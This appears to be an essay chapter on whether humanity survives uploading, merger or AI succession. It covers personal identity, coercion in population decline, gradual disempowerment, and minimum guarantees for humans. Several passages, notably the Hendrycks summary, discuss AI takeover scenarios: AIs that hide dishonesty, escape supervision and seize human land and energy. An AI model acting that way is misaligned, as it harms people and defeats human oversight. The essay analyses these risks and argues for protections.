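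Some defenders of psychological continuity add that a person survives only if exactly one later person continues their life. On this view, Maria would survive when the technician started the first machine but cease to exist when he started the second, even though nothing had happened to the first. Parfit concluded instead that identity cannot be what matters, because if one copy is about as good as survival, two copies cannot be as bad as death.

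Now suppose the scanner leaves Maria's brain intact, and she chats to her copy on a screen. If a doctor offered to kill her painlessly because the copy would carry on, she would surely refuse. It is hard to see why the copy would be a better substitute if the scanner had destroyed her brain an hour earlier. Parfit could reply that her refusal is natural but mistaken. Still, her refusal is a good reason to doubt that destructive scanning is as good as survival, even for someone who doesn't think living tissue is special.

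### Replacing the brain one part at a time

Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's original brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. He has gone to work throughout, and his wife has noticed no change in him.

If a man's biological parts are gradually replaced with digital ones over eight years, someone who believes in psychological continuity can say that he has survived. The case is harder for someone who believes in bodily continuity. Living bodies replace much of their material over time, so changing the parts need not end a life. But if the man survives, it is unclear why the same replacement would kill him if it took eight seconds. If he has died, it is hard to say when, because no month looks more like the time of death than the months before and after it.

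A defender of bodily continuity can answer that the person died gradually, just as a man can go bald without any single hair making the difference. That seems reasonable, but it makes survival a matter of degree, which is much of what Parfit argued for.

We could not rely on the man's own account. If the electronic parts did the same job as his neurons but produced no experience, his experience might fade while he kept saying he was fine, because the parts controlling his speech would send the same signals as before. No one knows how to make parts that do the same job, either. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and their candidates include neurons, hormones and the brain's supporting cells.

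### Whether humanity survives

Humanity has survived the deaths of everyone who was alive in 1850. In a merger, everyone might instead survive even though the human species has no members left. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations of humans remained. They leave the question open because they suspect that most current approaches to preventing extinction do not depend on the answer, though they say it could matter later. The answer already matters for deciding whether a merger would be a catastrophe.

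Whether uploaded or merged humans count as survivors depends on what we take humanity to be. The table applies four possible definitions to uploaded humans, to AIs that companies build from scratch, and to a band of biological humans who have forgotten everything we know.

| If humanity is its... | Uploaded humans | AIs built from scratch | Humans who have forgotten everything |
|---|---|---|---|
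| Biology | Not humanity | Not humanity | Humanity |
| Lineage | Humanity | Only if building them counts as descent | Humanity |
| Culture | Humanity, at least at first | Humanity if they carry on ours | Not humanity |
| Values | Humanity, unless they edit them | Humanity if they share ours | Perhaps humanity |

Culture and values do not define humanity well. People who lived 100,000 years ago knew none of our books or laws, but we count them as human, and we count murderers as human too. Culture and values are more useful for listing what we would like to last. Some of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied argue that machines could carry humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died, for example in a time capsule of knowledge and DNA. That would preserve something valuable, but humanity would not have survived if no one were left to use it.

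Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into another, because its descendants survive. Merging with digital minds might be a very fast version of this. However, lineage may matter less to people if only a few of them have many successors. If only 1 per cent of eight billion uploaded people each ran 1,000 copies of themselves, the other 99 per cent of people would make up only about 9 per cent of the resulting population. Critch and Krueger cite Hanson's idea of an economy in which most workers are emulations modified and selected for valuable work. Such workers might descend from humans but have little in common with most of us.

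*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies biological extinction as existential in its scenarios only because it assumes that humanity's prospects would disappear too. That assumption would not hold in a successful merger, since those prospects would survive.

### Altman on merging

Sam Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* presents merging with AI as "probably our best-case scenario". He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. Otherwise, he guesses, we will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. He thinks the merge has already begun, since phones direct what we do and algorithms influence how we feel.

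Altman's idea of a merge is broad enough to include putting electrodes in our brains or just becoming close friends with a chatbot, which would not raise the question of who survives. But The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes him telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "the full-on-crazy version" was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love that. He also signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for future uploading.

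His argument about conflict works only if nearly everyone merges. If a billion people declined, two groups would still want the same planet. Merged people could also fight one another, as humans always have.

On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. This is compatible with his earlier talk of merging, although The Nation contrasts the two. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* shows that the post was about jobs. Altman went on to say that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long run. Someone can promise not to replace workers and still hope that those workers will one day upload themselves, since uploading would be an extreme form of augmentation. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* later added that automating everything was "not the future we want", but that also concerns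 what people will do rather than whether they will remain biological.

### Torres's two kinds of extinction

Émile Torres argues that merging would end our species as surely as AI succession would. In Truthdig, Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Universal uploading and the dying-out case would both be terminal but not final.

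Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to using "successionism" only for the view that AIs built from scratch should displace us, because readers may assume that everyone who rejects this view wants our species to continue. Some of them want to turn our species into something else, and Torres calls them pro-extinctionist, along with those who want AIs to displace us.

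This is a fair criticism of the label. Someone who opposes AI successors but hopes everyone will upload is a poor ally for a person who wants biological humans to exist in 500 years. But "pro-extinctionist" also hides a difference that is large to anyone who does not want to die. If uploading preserves people, those who choose it will be there to see the future, whereas in the dying-out case they will be dead.

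Torres also draws rather strong conclusions from what people have said. Dario Amodei, for example, wrote that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and warned that they carry risks, but that does not show that he wants biological humans to disappear. Torres grants that someone could want posthumans and humans to coexist, but does not think this would last.

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, questions the broader label that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. One of these is transhumanism, which Brennan describes as the belief that we should develop and use technologies to enhance humans, from indefinitely long lives to echolocation. Someone could want both of these enhancements without wanting to give up their body.

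Transhumanists can reply to Torres that a change people choose is not extinction. The descendants of Latin speakers gradually came to speak Italian or Spanish, and nobody thinks a people died out. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise presents the fusion of humans and machines as a possible next stage of human evolution that could help us keep our grasp on the world.

However, choice alone cannot make the difference, because people also choose not to have children in the dying-out case. Critch and Krueger note that humanity could go extinct willingly, with the power to stop at every point. The transhumanist must also claim that the people who change still exist afterwards. That is convincing for someone with a better memory or an artificial heart, but for someone whose brain was destroyed by a scanner when they were uploaded, it depends on whether the theory of identity behind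 the claim is right.

### What defining "human" would settle

Agreeing on a definition of "human" would answer Critch and Krueger's question, but nobody would learn anything new about the future from it. If the word covered only biological members of our species, Altman would have to accept that universal uploading would end humanity, though he could add that the people would still exist. If it also covered uploads, Torres would have to accept that humanity had survived, but could add that *Homo sapiens* had died out.

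Maria could not learn from a definition whether she will wake up. Parfit thought there might be nothing further to discover once we knew all the facts about her brain and the upload. But those facts include whether the upload can feel, which does not depend on what we call it.

People could also agree on what "survivor" means and still disagree about what to value. Panickssery accepts gradual change but not replacement, so she would have to decide whether uploading is gradual change or replacement.

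A definition of "human" would also not help a man who did not want to upload. He would need to know whether there would still be farms, doctors and someone to marry, whether or not his neighbours' digital selves counted as human.

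## How a replacement without killing can still be forced

A man who refuses to upload might give in when the last hospital that treats biological bodies closes. Nobody has threatened him, but it would be odd to say that he freely chose to leave his body. The same doubt applies to the dying-out case, in which people by definition choose to stop having children. Their choice is poor evidence of what they want if every other option was terrible.

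### What counts as coercion

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what someone does. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisoning someone, from volitional coercion, in which the victim still acts, such as by handing over money to a robber who threatens to kill them. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept.

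It can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. In an example from Robert Nozick, a man who beats his slave every morning says he will not do so tomorrow if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the man ought to behave. Suppose, similarly, that digital minds own all the farmland and give food to anyone who agrees to be sterilised. This looks like an offer if people would otherwise starve, but like a threat if they had a right to some of the land.

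Kiener reports that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group to do the coercing. A drought can leave a farmer no choice but to sell his cattle, but it cannot coerce him. The table compares coercion with three other ways a couple who wanted a child might end up without one.

| | What happens to the couple | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Officials threaten to jail them if they have a child | Someone who uses force or threats |
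| Deception | A clinic's AI tells them, falsely, that any child of theirs would be ill | Someone who misleads them |
| Manipulation | A company designs AI companions that make them lose interest in each other | Someone who plays on their feelings or habits |
| No acceptable alternative | They cannot afford to feed three people | Possibly nobody |

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts on which manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, and others on which it tricks or pressures them. If the company in the table only wants subscribers and never thinks about birth rates, it would be harder to say that it had manipulated anyone out of having a child, though the effect on births would be the same.

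People can have no acceptable alternatives even when everyone around them praises freedom. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) quotes a passage from *Catch-22* in which a mess officer who detests coercion charges so much for food that the men must hand over all their pay or starve. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, whom Bornschein quotes, calls a choice non-voluntary if someone makes it because they believe the alternatives are unacceptable. Nozick thought whether a choice was voluntary depended on whether other people had acted within their rights, as *Coercive Wage Offers* explains. If landlords and employers respect everyone's rights, a couple who cannot afford a child are childless voluntarily according to Nozick, but not according to Olsaretti. Nozick's test helps to decide whom to blame, but Olsaretti's is better for finding out whether people wanted humanity to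 die out, because this couple wanted a child.

### When dying out would be a choice

Humanity would die out by choice only if people were free of threats and knew the truth about their own prospects and their successors. It would not be a choice if someone had engineered their lack of interest in children. People would also need homes, food, medical care and time to raise a child if they wanted one, and later generations would need the same so that they could choose differently.

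If births stayed low even when every family could have a house and years of paid leave, childlessness would look like a real preference. Poverty cannot fully explain today's low birth rates, since people in rich countries generally have fewer children than people in poor ones. But many people in rich countries tell pollsters they would like more children than they have, so the decline seems only partly chosen.

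A population can shrink quickly without anyone dying before old age. Suppose everyone lives to 90, generations are 30 years apart, and women have 1.0 births each on average, a rate South Korea fell below in 2018. Each generation is then half the size of the one before, as in Trisel's slow decline. The table starts with 8.1 billion people, spread evenly by age, and gives numbers in millions.

| Year | Aged 0–29 | Aged 30–59 | Aged 60–89 | Total |
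|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
| 30 | 1,350 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 6,750 |
| 60 | 675 | 1,350 | 2,700 | 4,725 |
| 90 | 338 | 675 | 1,350 | 2,363 |
| 120 | 169 | 338 | 675 | 1,182 |

The population has fallen by 17 per cent after 30 years, which might not alarm anyone, but after four generations it has fallen by 85 per cent and more than half of those left are over 60.

People could still change course. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people. At this rate, it would take another 450 years to fall below 40,000. If women went back in year 120 to having two children each, the population would settle at about 500 million. But by then, other owners might have taken the land and houses those families would need.

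### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a replacement could be forced without a plot or an attack. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people, and that they will gradually stop doing so if AI removes that dependence.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody wants their work. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, and managers who insist on checking the AI's decisions slow their company down. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so employers find fewer qualified applicants and automate sooner. Money then goes to the owners of AI, or to AI systems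 that in effect own themselves, and businesses produce what these customers want.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. This has given rulers a reason to educate their subjects and grant them political rights. Governments funded by oil have less reason to listen to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar. Automated soldiers, unlike human ones, might never refuse an order. Elections could continue even if politicians relied on AI to explain the law and tell them how to change it.

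Ideas have also depended on people to survive. A creed that ruined its followers usually died out with them, as the Shakers' rule of celibacy nearly has. If AI systems can pass ideas to one another, a creed that discourages people from having children could keep spreading while its human followers disappear.

One institution may not be able to repair another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and his co-authors point out that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

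### One household

Lena keeps the accounts for a haulage firm, and her husband Omar is an electrician. They earn 4,000 a month between them and spend 2,000 on rent, food and power. They could afford a child, which would cost another 1,000 a month, but they decide to wait a few years.

At first AI makes them both more productive, and their income rises to 5,000. But data centre operators are bidding for land and electricity, so essentials now cost 3,000 and a child would cost 1,500. Lena and Omar could just afford one. Then a rival haulage firm automates its accounts, Lena's firm has to do the same to survive, and a few years later robots take over most of Omar's work. The government pays the couple 3,000 a month. Essentials cost 2,900 and a child would cost 1,600, so they would be 1,500 short. They are now in their forties and no longer talk about having a child.

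Nobody in this story wanted Lena and Omar to be childless. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic needs, and classifies the harm as unintentional. On the usual definition, nobody coerced the couple. But Kiener describes a view on which even an offer can be coercive if the person making it has blocked a better option. If an AI company had lobbied against building cheap houses and then offered to sell couples like them a robot child, its offer would come close to coercion on that view.

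The rising cost of land and energy is the least certain part of this scenario. AI might make solar panels and houses much cheaper, and a very rich economy could feed every human with a tiny fraction of its output. Kulveit and his co-authors allow for a milder outcome in which people stay prosperous but lose influence. In that case, Lena and Omar could have their child, and humanity would become a comfortable minority.

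Millions of couples like them would presumably also do something about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and his co-authors describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the slide, such as strikes or a political movement. People also act on what they expect, so fear of being replaced could cause an upheaval long before AI was able to replace anyone, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

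Jedlička is surely right that people would resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons why resistance might fail, including AI surveillance that lets a government stop protests before they start. But a government that crushed its opponents would be using force. An unwanted replacement would stay peaceful only if people never fought it hard enough to provoke a violent response. That could happen if each step was small and came with compensation, but it seems less likely than either a successful revolt or a violent crackdown.

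### Who could agree to it

No institution could ask everyone whether humanity should be replaced, and the United Nations represents governments, many of which were not freely elected. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) claims that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over, and that the few who do have far too much power over the future. No survey has established this, but it is up to those who want to replace humanity to show that people agree.

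Even a fair vote would not be enough. If 95 per cent of people voted for extinction, more than 400 million would be on the losing side. Majorities can reasonably bind minorities when everyone has to follow the same rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, and the losers can usually try again at the next election. But most people can stop having children while the rest carry on. A majority that insisted on extinction would have to use force to stop the others from having children.

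Voluntary extinction requires nearly everyone to agree, in every generation. If each woman in a community of 10,000 had six children, the community would triple every generation and pass eight billion people in 13 generations. Such growth could not continue forever, and many of the children would leave, but the Amish in North America have doubled in number roughly every 20 years. Groups like them would gradually replace the people who chose to die out. If humanity disappeared anyway, we should suspect that something had stopped the people who wanted to continue.

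Children cannot agree to be the last generation. Every child is born into a world other people made, but the last children would also watch their schools close and might never find a partner. Torres quotes Finneron-Burns's condition that extinction have "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests", which would protect these children once they were born. The unborn can neither agree nor refuse. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought even unanimous consent would not be enough, and called a universal refusal to have children the greatest crime imaginable.

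### Whether humans and digital minds could live side by side

The minority case assumes that humans and far more capable digital minds can share a world indefinitely. Torres doubts this would last. The digital minds might well agree with Shiller that they could put our land and energy to better use. Torres also complains that people who look forward to AI rule have not thought about how the transition would happen when most people oppose it.

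Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so even enemies usually do better by making a deal. Political scientists explain many wars as failures to reach such a deal. The two sides may disagree about who would win, or one may be growing stronger and be unable to convince the other that it will keep the deal later. AI would make both problems worse, because its abilities are hard to measure and might grow quickly. Humans might want to strike while they still could, and digital minds would know this.

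Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants a conflict:

1. AI systems vary, because customers give them different goals and limits.
2. Companies copy the designs that do best and drop the rest.
3. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less scrupulous system tends to do better.
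4. People supervise AI systems less as they get used to them, and eventually AI systems design their own replacements.
5. Over many generations, the systems that survive will therefore be those that pursue their own interests, with little regard for humans.

Unscrupulous systems could become the majority with only a small advantage in growth. If one system in a thousand is unscrupulous and such systems multiply 10 per cent faster than the others in each generation, they will make up 93 per cent of the total after 100 generations. That would take about two years if a new generation appeared every week.

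But natural selection does not always favour selfishness. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the friendly ones, and customers who sued or abandoned dishonest AI systems would likewise favour honest ones. Hendrycks replies that they would also favour systems that hid their dishonesty well. He is most persuasive about the stage at which AI systems choose which others to copy, because human customers would no longer do the selecting. He does not think the outcome is certain, and suggests countering it by designing AI systems' motives carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation.

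### Whether law and trade would protect the weaker side

Hanson has long argued that AI systems would need law and property to keep the peace among themselves. If they robbed humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. Barnett adds that being weak is normal. Everyone else together could easily overpower any one of us, but the law keeps most of us safe. Retired people live on their savings without working, and nobody takes their houses. Humans could similarly live on land, shares and pensions, and trade with AIs to the benefit of both.

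AIs would have less reason to support humans than workers have to support retirees, because workers expect to retire one day and most of them have parents, while AIs would never become human. Living on savings would also be harder if AIs were better investors. If a family's savings grew by 5 per cent a year while land prices rose by 10 per cent, after 50 years the family would have over 11 times as much money but could buy only a tenth as much land. A family that already owned a farm would be much safer, as long as it could pay the taxes.

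History offers some support to both sides. Barnett's comparison with the aristocracy suggests that people can lose influence without becoming poor. But Kulveit and his co-authors cite England's landowners as evidence that owning capital does not preserve influence, and most people own far less than those landowners did.

Oil states show that people can live well under a government that hardly needs their taxes. Citizens of Qatar are rich, although they have little say in how the country is run. But in Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich on oil while most people stayed poor. Both governments still need some of their people as soldiers and officials, but a government run by AI might not.

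The history of Native Americans is more worrying. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but Congress took them in 1877, after prospectors had found gold. Ten years later Congress began dividing reservations into family plots and opening the remaining land to settlers. Many families then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native Americans held about 48 million acres, down from 138 million in 1887. Wars had made this possible, but much of the later loss came through statutes and sales. Laws and property rights did little to protect Native Americans, because the stronger side wrote the laws.

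Yet most societies also protect people who can neither fight nor trade, such as babies and severely disabled people, because others love them or think they matter. Digital minds that cared about humans might do the same, even if they had to give something up. If they didn't care, humans would have to rely on Hanson's argument that taking their property would make every other owner fear for their own. But when the Sioux lost the Black Hills, American settlers kept trusting their own property deeds.

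## No coercion and the survival of those who wish to continue

The Sioux lost the Black Hills despite having a treaty. Humans who want no part in a replacement might also need a promise from the stronger side, and we need to know what it should say before asking who would keep it. A floor is a minimum condition on the future that people with opposed views could all accept. Someone who longs for digital successors and someone who dreads them might agree that nobody should commit murder to make room for such successors, and perhaps agree on much more.

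### Four candidate floors

Each of these floors includes the ones before it:

1. **No killing.** Nobody ends human lives to bring about the replacement.
2. **No coercion.** Nobody uses force or threats to make people upload themselves or stop having children.
3. **Continuation.** Humans who wish to continue may live on as humans and have children.
4. **Provision.** They also keep enough land, energy and legal protection to do so.

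A government that sterilised everyone by force would kill nobody. A company that secretly put a contraceptive in the water supply would not threaten anyone, but it would stop people who wanted children from having them. Nobody stopped Lena and Omar from having a child, but they could not afford one.

Even the provision floor gives humans no say in what happens outside their own territory, which many people care about. Of the ways of losing power that Chin and colleagues take from Adam Bales, a ban on coercion would rule out most domination, and guaranteed land and energy would prevent the worst incapacitation. But AI could still disenfranchise humans completely without breaching any of the four floors. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will want more, though others may not miss it much. Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most of humanity already has no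 influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states.

Land and energy are not always enough either. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. A human community could likewise have plenty of land but nobody who remembers how to run a hospital.

### Who accepts which floor

In the table, a plain "yes" or "no" is based on what a view's holders have said, while "probably" means we inferred the answer from the rest of their view.

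| Position | No killing | No coercion | Continuation | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Probably yes | Probably yes | Unclear | Probably no |
| Sutton | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes | Unclear |
| Shiller | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, except for a token number |
| Strict maximisers of pleasure | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
| Person-affecting views that count only the living | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably, for people alive now | Probably, for people alive now |
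| Secular humanists such as Panickssery and Frick | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
| Catholic authorities | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Handoverists such as Alexander | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |

In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, Faggella introduces an interview as part of a series on posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". According to Vox, he told the audience at his New York symposium that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. Neither remark implies that anyone should torment or destroy humans. He hopes people will *want* the successor, so nobody should need to force it on them. But he would have little reason to reserve land for people who spread the flame of consciousness less well.

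Sutton has been clearer about coercion. He told Patel that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 conference session at which Sutton suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens than tools, and imagined them working peacefully with humans even when their goals differed. But Sutton also warned Patel against feeling entitled because we were here first. Someone can oppose coercion and still deny that humans may keep the largest share of land forever, so it is hard to say how much land Sutton would guarantee them.

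Although Shiller wants to engineer human extinction, he does not reject the continuation floor, since he would not bar anyone from having children. But he rejects provision for continued human life, so the permission means little in practice. He makes an exception for only a token number of humans, because he thinks that if preserving a species has value in itself, a few members are unlikely to provide less of that value than many.

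The person-affecting row has the oddest result. People alive today want to have children and see them grow up safely, so their interests support both of the stronger floors for a while. But setting aside farmland for the humans of 2300 would leave living people worse off and benefit nobody who counts yet on this view.

Catholics might think the floors are too low. Vox quotes Leo XIV's statement that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human", and the floors contain no such duty. They protect people who want to continue rather than the species, so humanity could end without anyone breaching even the provision floor if everybody freely chose to upload or to have no children.

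Not everyone accepts even the ban on killing. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a speaker who imagines AIs taking over and killing us all, and asks, "is it so bad?" It also repeats a *New York Times* account in which Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Page may have had a peaceful contest in mind, but people who lost a peaceful contest for food would still go hungry.

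### Bostrom's compromise

Strict maximisers of pleasure are the hardest people to bring into an agreement, because they would give up any floor for a large enough gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests a deal that might suit them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains how the question arises.

If pleasure were the only thing of value, the best use of any matter would be to turn it into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains fall far short of this, so a superintelligent AI that acted on the theory would kill us and use our atoms to make hedonium. Häggström points out that we could expect every superintelligence to act on such a theory only if there were an objective moral truth, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it,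 and knowing it compelled the agent to obey. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and he is sceptical that an objective moral truth exists.

If the theory were true but an AI could ignore it, the AI's designers could choose its values and would have to decide between what was best for humanity and what was best for the universe. Bostrom proposes giving "*almost* the entire accessible universe" to hedonium and keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. He expects they could build wonderful civilisations there for billions of years, while a hundred billion galaxies would still be available for pleasure.

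The preserve takes about one part in 100 billion of the reachable universe by his count, which is like giving up a third of a second from a thousand years. His count is a round number, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but even if only a billion galaxies were reachable, the preserve would take one part in a billion.

A strict maximiser can object that the fraction is irrelevant. A rich man who could save a thousand children by selling his yacht cannot excuse himself by saying that a thousand is a tiny fraction of all the children in the world. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If the matter and energy around each could support 10 billion blissful minds, the preserve would prevent 10²¹ minds from existing at any one time, or more than 100 billion for every human now alive.

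The usual answer is that the maximiser might be wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a million chance that the end of humanity would be a loss equal to half of everything the future could be worth. Giving humans nothing then has an expected loss of one part in two million of the future's value. That is 50,000 times the loss from setting aside the preserve, which reduces the future's value by one part in 100 billion.

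This calculation assumes that the rival moral theories share a scale, which she might deny. The loss of humanity might be as bad as the loss of a trillion blissful minds, but that is only a billionth of the number the galaxy could hold. She would then refuse to give up the galaxy even if she were *certain* that the loss was that bad. She might still accept a smaller preserve. Preserving only the Solar System would mean 10 billion fewer minds on the same assumptions, so she should agree if she saw more than a 1 per cent chance that humanity's end would be that bad.

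Bostrom has elsewhere suggested a way to avoid choosing a common scale, which is to imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. Delegates who cared mainly about human survival would gladly give up every other galaxy to keep one, so the delegates who wanted to maximise pleasure would get nearly all they wanted. But a maximiser who has no doubts about her theory would have no reason to give the other delegates any seats.

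### Children, growing neighbours and a last village

Adults might choose to live in a human preserve, but their children would be born there. If people outside could expect a thousand healthy years, parents who hid this from their children would be keeping them human by deception. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have heard from the children. A minimum guarantee for those who *wish* to continue has to let young people learn about the alternatives and leave if they choose.

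That could empty the preserve without anyone breaching the floor. If each couple has four children and 60 per cent of them leave, every generation will be 20 per cent smaller, and after ten generations only about 11 per cent of the population will remain. Other children might want to stay but alter themselves. Sigal Samuel, in Vox, concedes that we cannot expect humans to look the same in a thousand years. If the preserve's rules protected only people with unmodified bodies, a family could lose its home because a daughter had improved her eyesight.

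No one can promise people as many children as they like. If a population of eight billion doubled every 20 years, it would reach 10²¹ in about 740 years, enough to fill the Milky Way at 10 billion people per star. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so people would run out of room long before they could spread through it. The right to have children therefore has to mean the right to have enough to keep the community going, and more only where there is room.

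The same limit should apply to digital minds. Suppose the preserve uses 1 per cent of the available energy, and the digital population outside uses the rest and doubles every year. Seizing the preserve would let that population grow for just over five more days before it faced the same shortage, with no humans left to take energy from.

A digital population that had stopped growing would have a better case against reserving 1 per cent of resources for humans, because the extra 1 per cent would help it permanently. If humans were one in 100,000 of all minds, they would also be using about a thousand times their equal share, and Sutton's complaint about entitlement would have some force. This is a reason to promise humans a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. A civilisation that collected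 most of the Sun's light could supply every human generously with a tiny fraction of it.

Now suppose that only 3,000 people still want to be human. That is within the range of estimates Torres cites for the smallest population that could last, so they might or might not survive by themselves. If an epidemic struck, they might need doctors from outside. If digital minds own all the laboratories and have hired or replaced everyone who could have made a vaccine, they owe the village some help, even if the floor would otherwise require only that they leave it alone.

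A village of 3,000 might also satisfy Shiller, but for a different reason. He would keep humans for the sake of diversity, so those in charge could decide how many the world needed. Under the continuation floor, the number depends on how many people want to continue. If two billion did, a village of 3,000 would leave out nearly all of them. If the villagers decided to have no more children, nobody could make them continue for the sake of diversity.

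### A truce or a consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways for people who disagree deeply to live under the same rules. In a truce, or *modus vivendi*, each side keeps the rules because it would lose too much by breaking them. In an overlapping consensus, each side keeps them for moral reasons of its own. Rawls thought that Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had at best a truce. Both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. His test is whether people would still keep the rules if they became much more powerful.

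The ban on coercion does fairly well on this test, because none of the reasons for it depends on humans being able to fight back. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, Catholics believe in human dignity, and Shiller respects people's wishes about having children. The provision floor looks more like a truce, because Shiller and probably Faggella would rather use the resources for something else.

Agreement among humans to rule out coercion and protect those who wish to continue would not be enough. Once digital minds held most of the power, they would have to uphold these protections, and a truce with people who could no longer hurt them would not last.

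Alexander's AI soldiers could guard the floor in addition to democracy. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he also considers requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve every military order with private digital keys, but he doubts anyone would set this up. He worries that defenders of freedom have to win "infinity times in a row", because a would-be dictator has to win only once. The same problem would apply to Bostrom's preserve, which he wants to last for billions of years. A guardian with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any century has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand.

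Several independent guardians would be safer than one if each could step in when another failed. Sutton argues in *The future of AI* that with AI, as with people, we should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. Decentralisation would remove the danger of a single guardian turning on us. However, some of the AIs would still have to stop any that broke the rules, and they would need a reason to do so.

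*Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, argues that the AI should sustain the conditions humans need to live because this would show future collaborators that it could be trusted. The paper also warns the AI that its designers may have hidden something in its programming that would harm it if it acted against humans. The appeal to reputation could work among many AIs of similar strength, but an AI with no equals would not need anyone's trust. The warning would work only until the AI had examined its own programming thoroughly.

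A preserve for humans would take few resources, but that does not guarantee that digital minds would provide one. Yudkowsky points out that a man with $170 billion will not give you $77 just because he would never miss it. But India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose small population could not enforce the rule. India protects the islanders because enough people think it should, although it helps that few people want anything the island has.

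People also disagree about what history suggests. Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us* notes that humans last shared the Earth with other minds that could speak and make tools 40,000 years ago, in ice-age Europe, and that those minds died out at least partly because of us. At the conference Rifat describes, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said there was virtually no record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Both could be right, because our ancestors may have taken the best hunting grounds without ever setting out to kill every Neanderthal. In that case, a guarantee of land might have saved the Neanderthals, while a ban on killing would not have.

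Designers could try to make keeping the floor one of an AI's basic goals. Häggström explains that such a goal might last because an AI has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. An AI that wants to protect humans will usually see that it would protect them less well if it stopped wanting to.

He also describes an exception. In it, a stronger AI captures one that wants only to make paperclips, and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. The stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, if the captive changes its own goal to preserving ecosystems. The captive agrees because this will result in more paperclips. A guardian of humanity might similarly surrender a planet to save a village.

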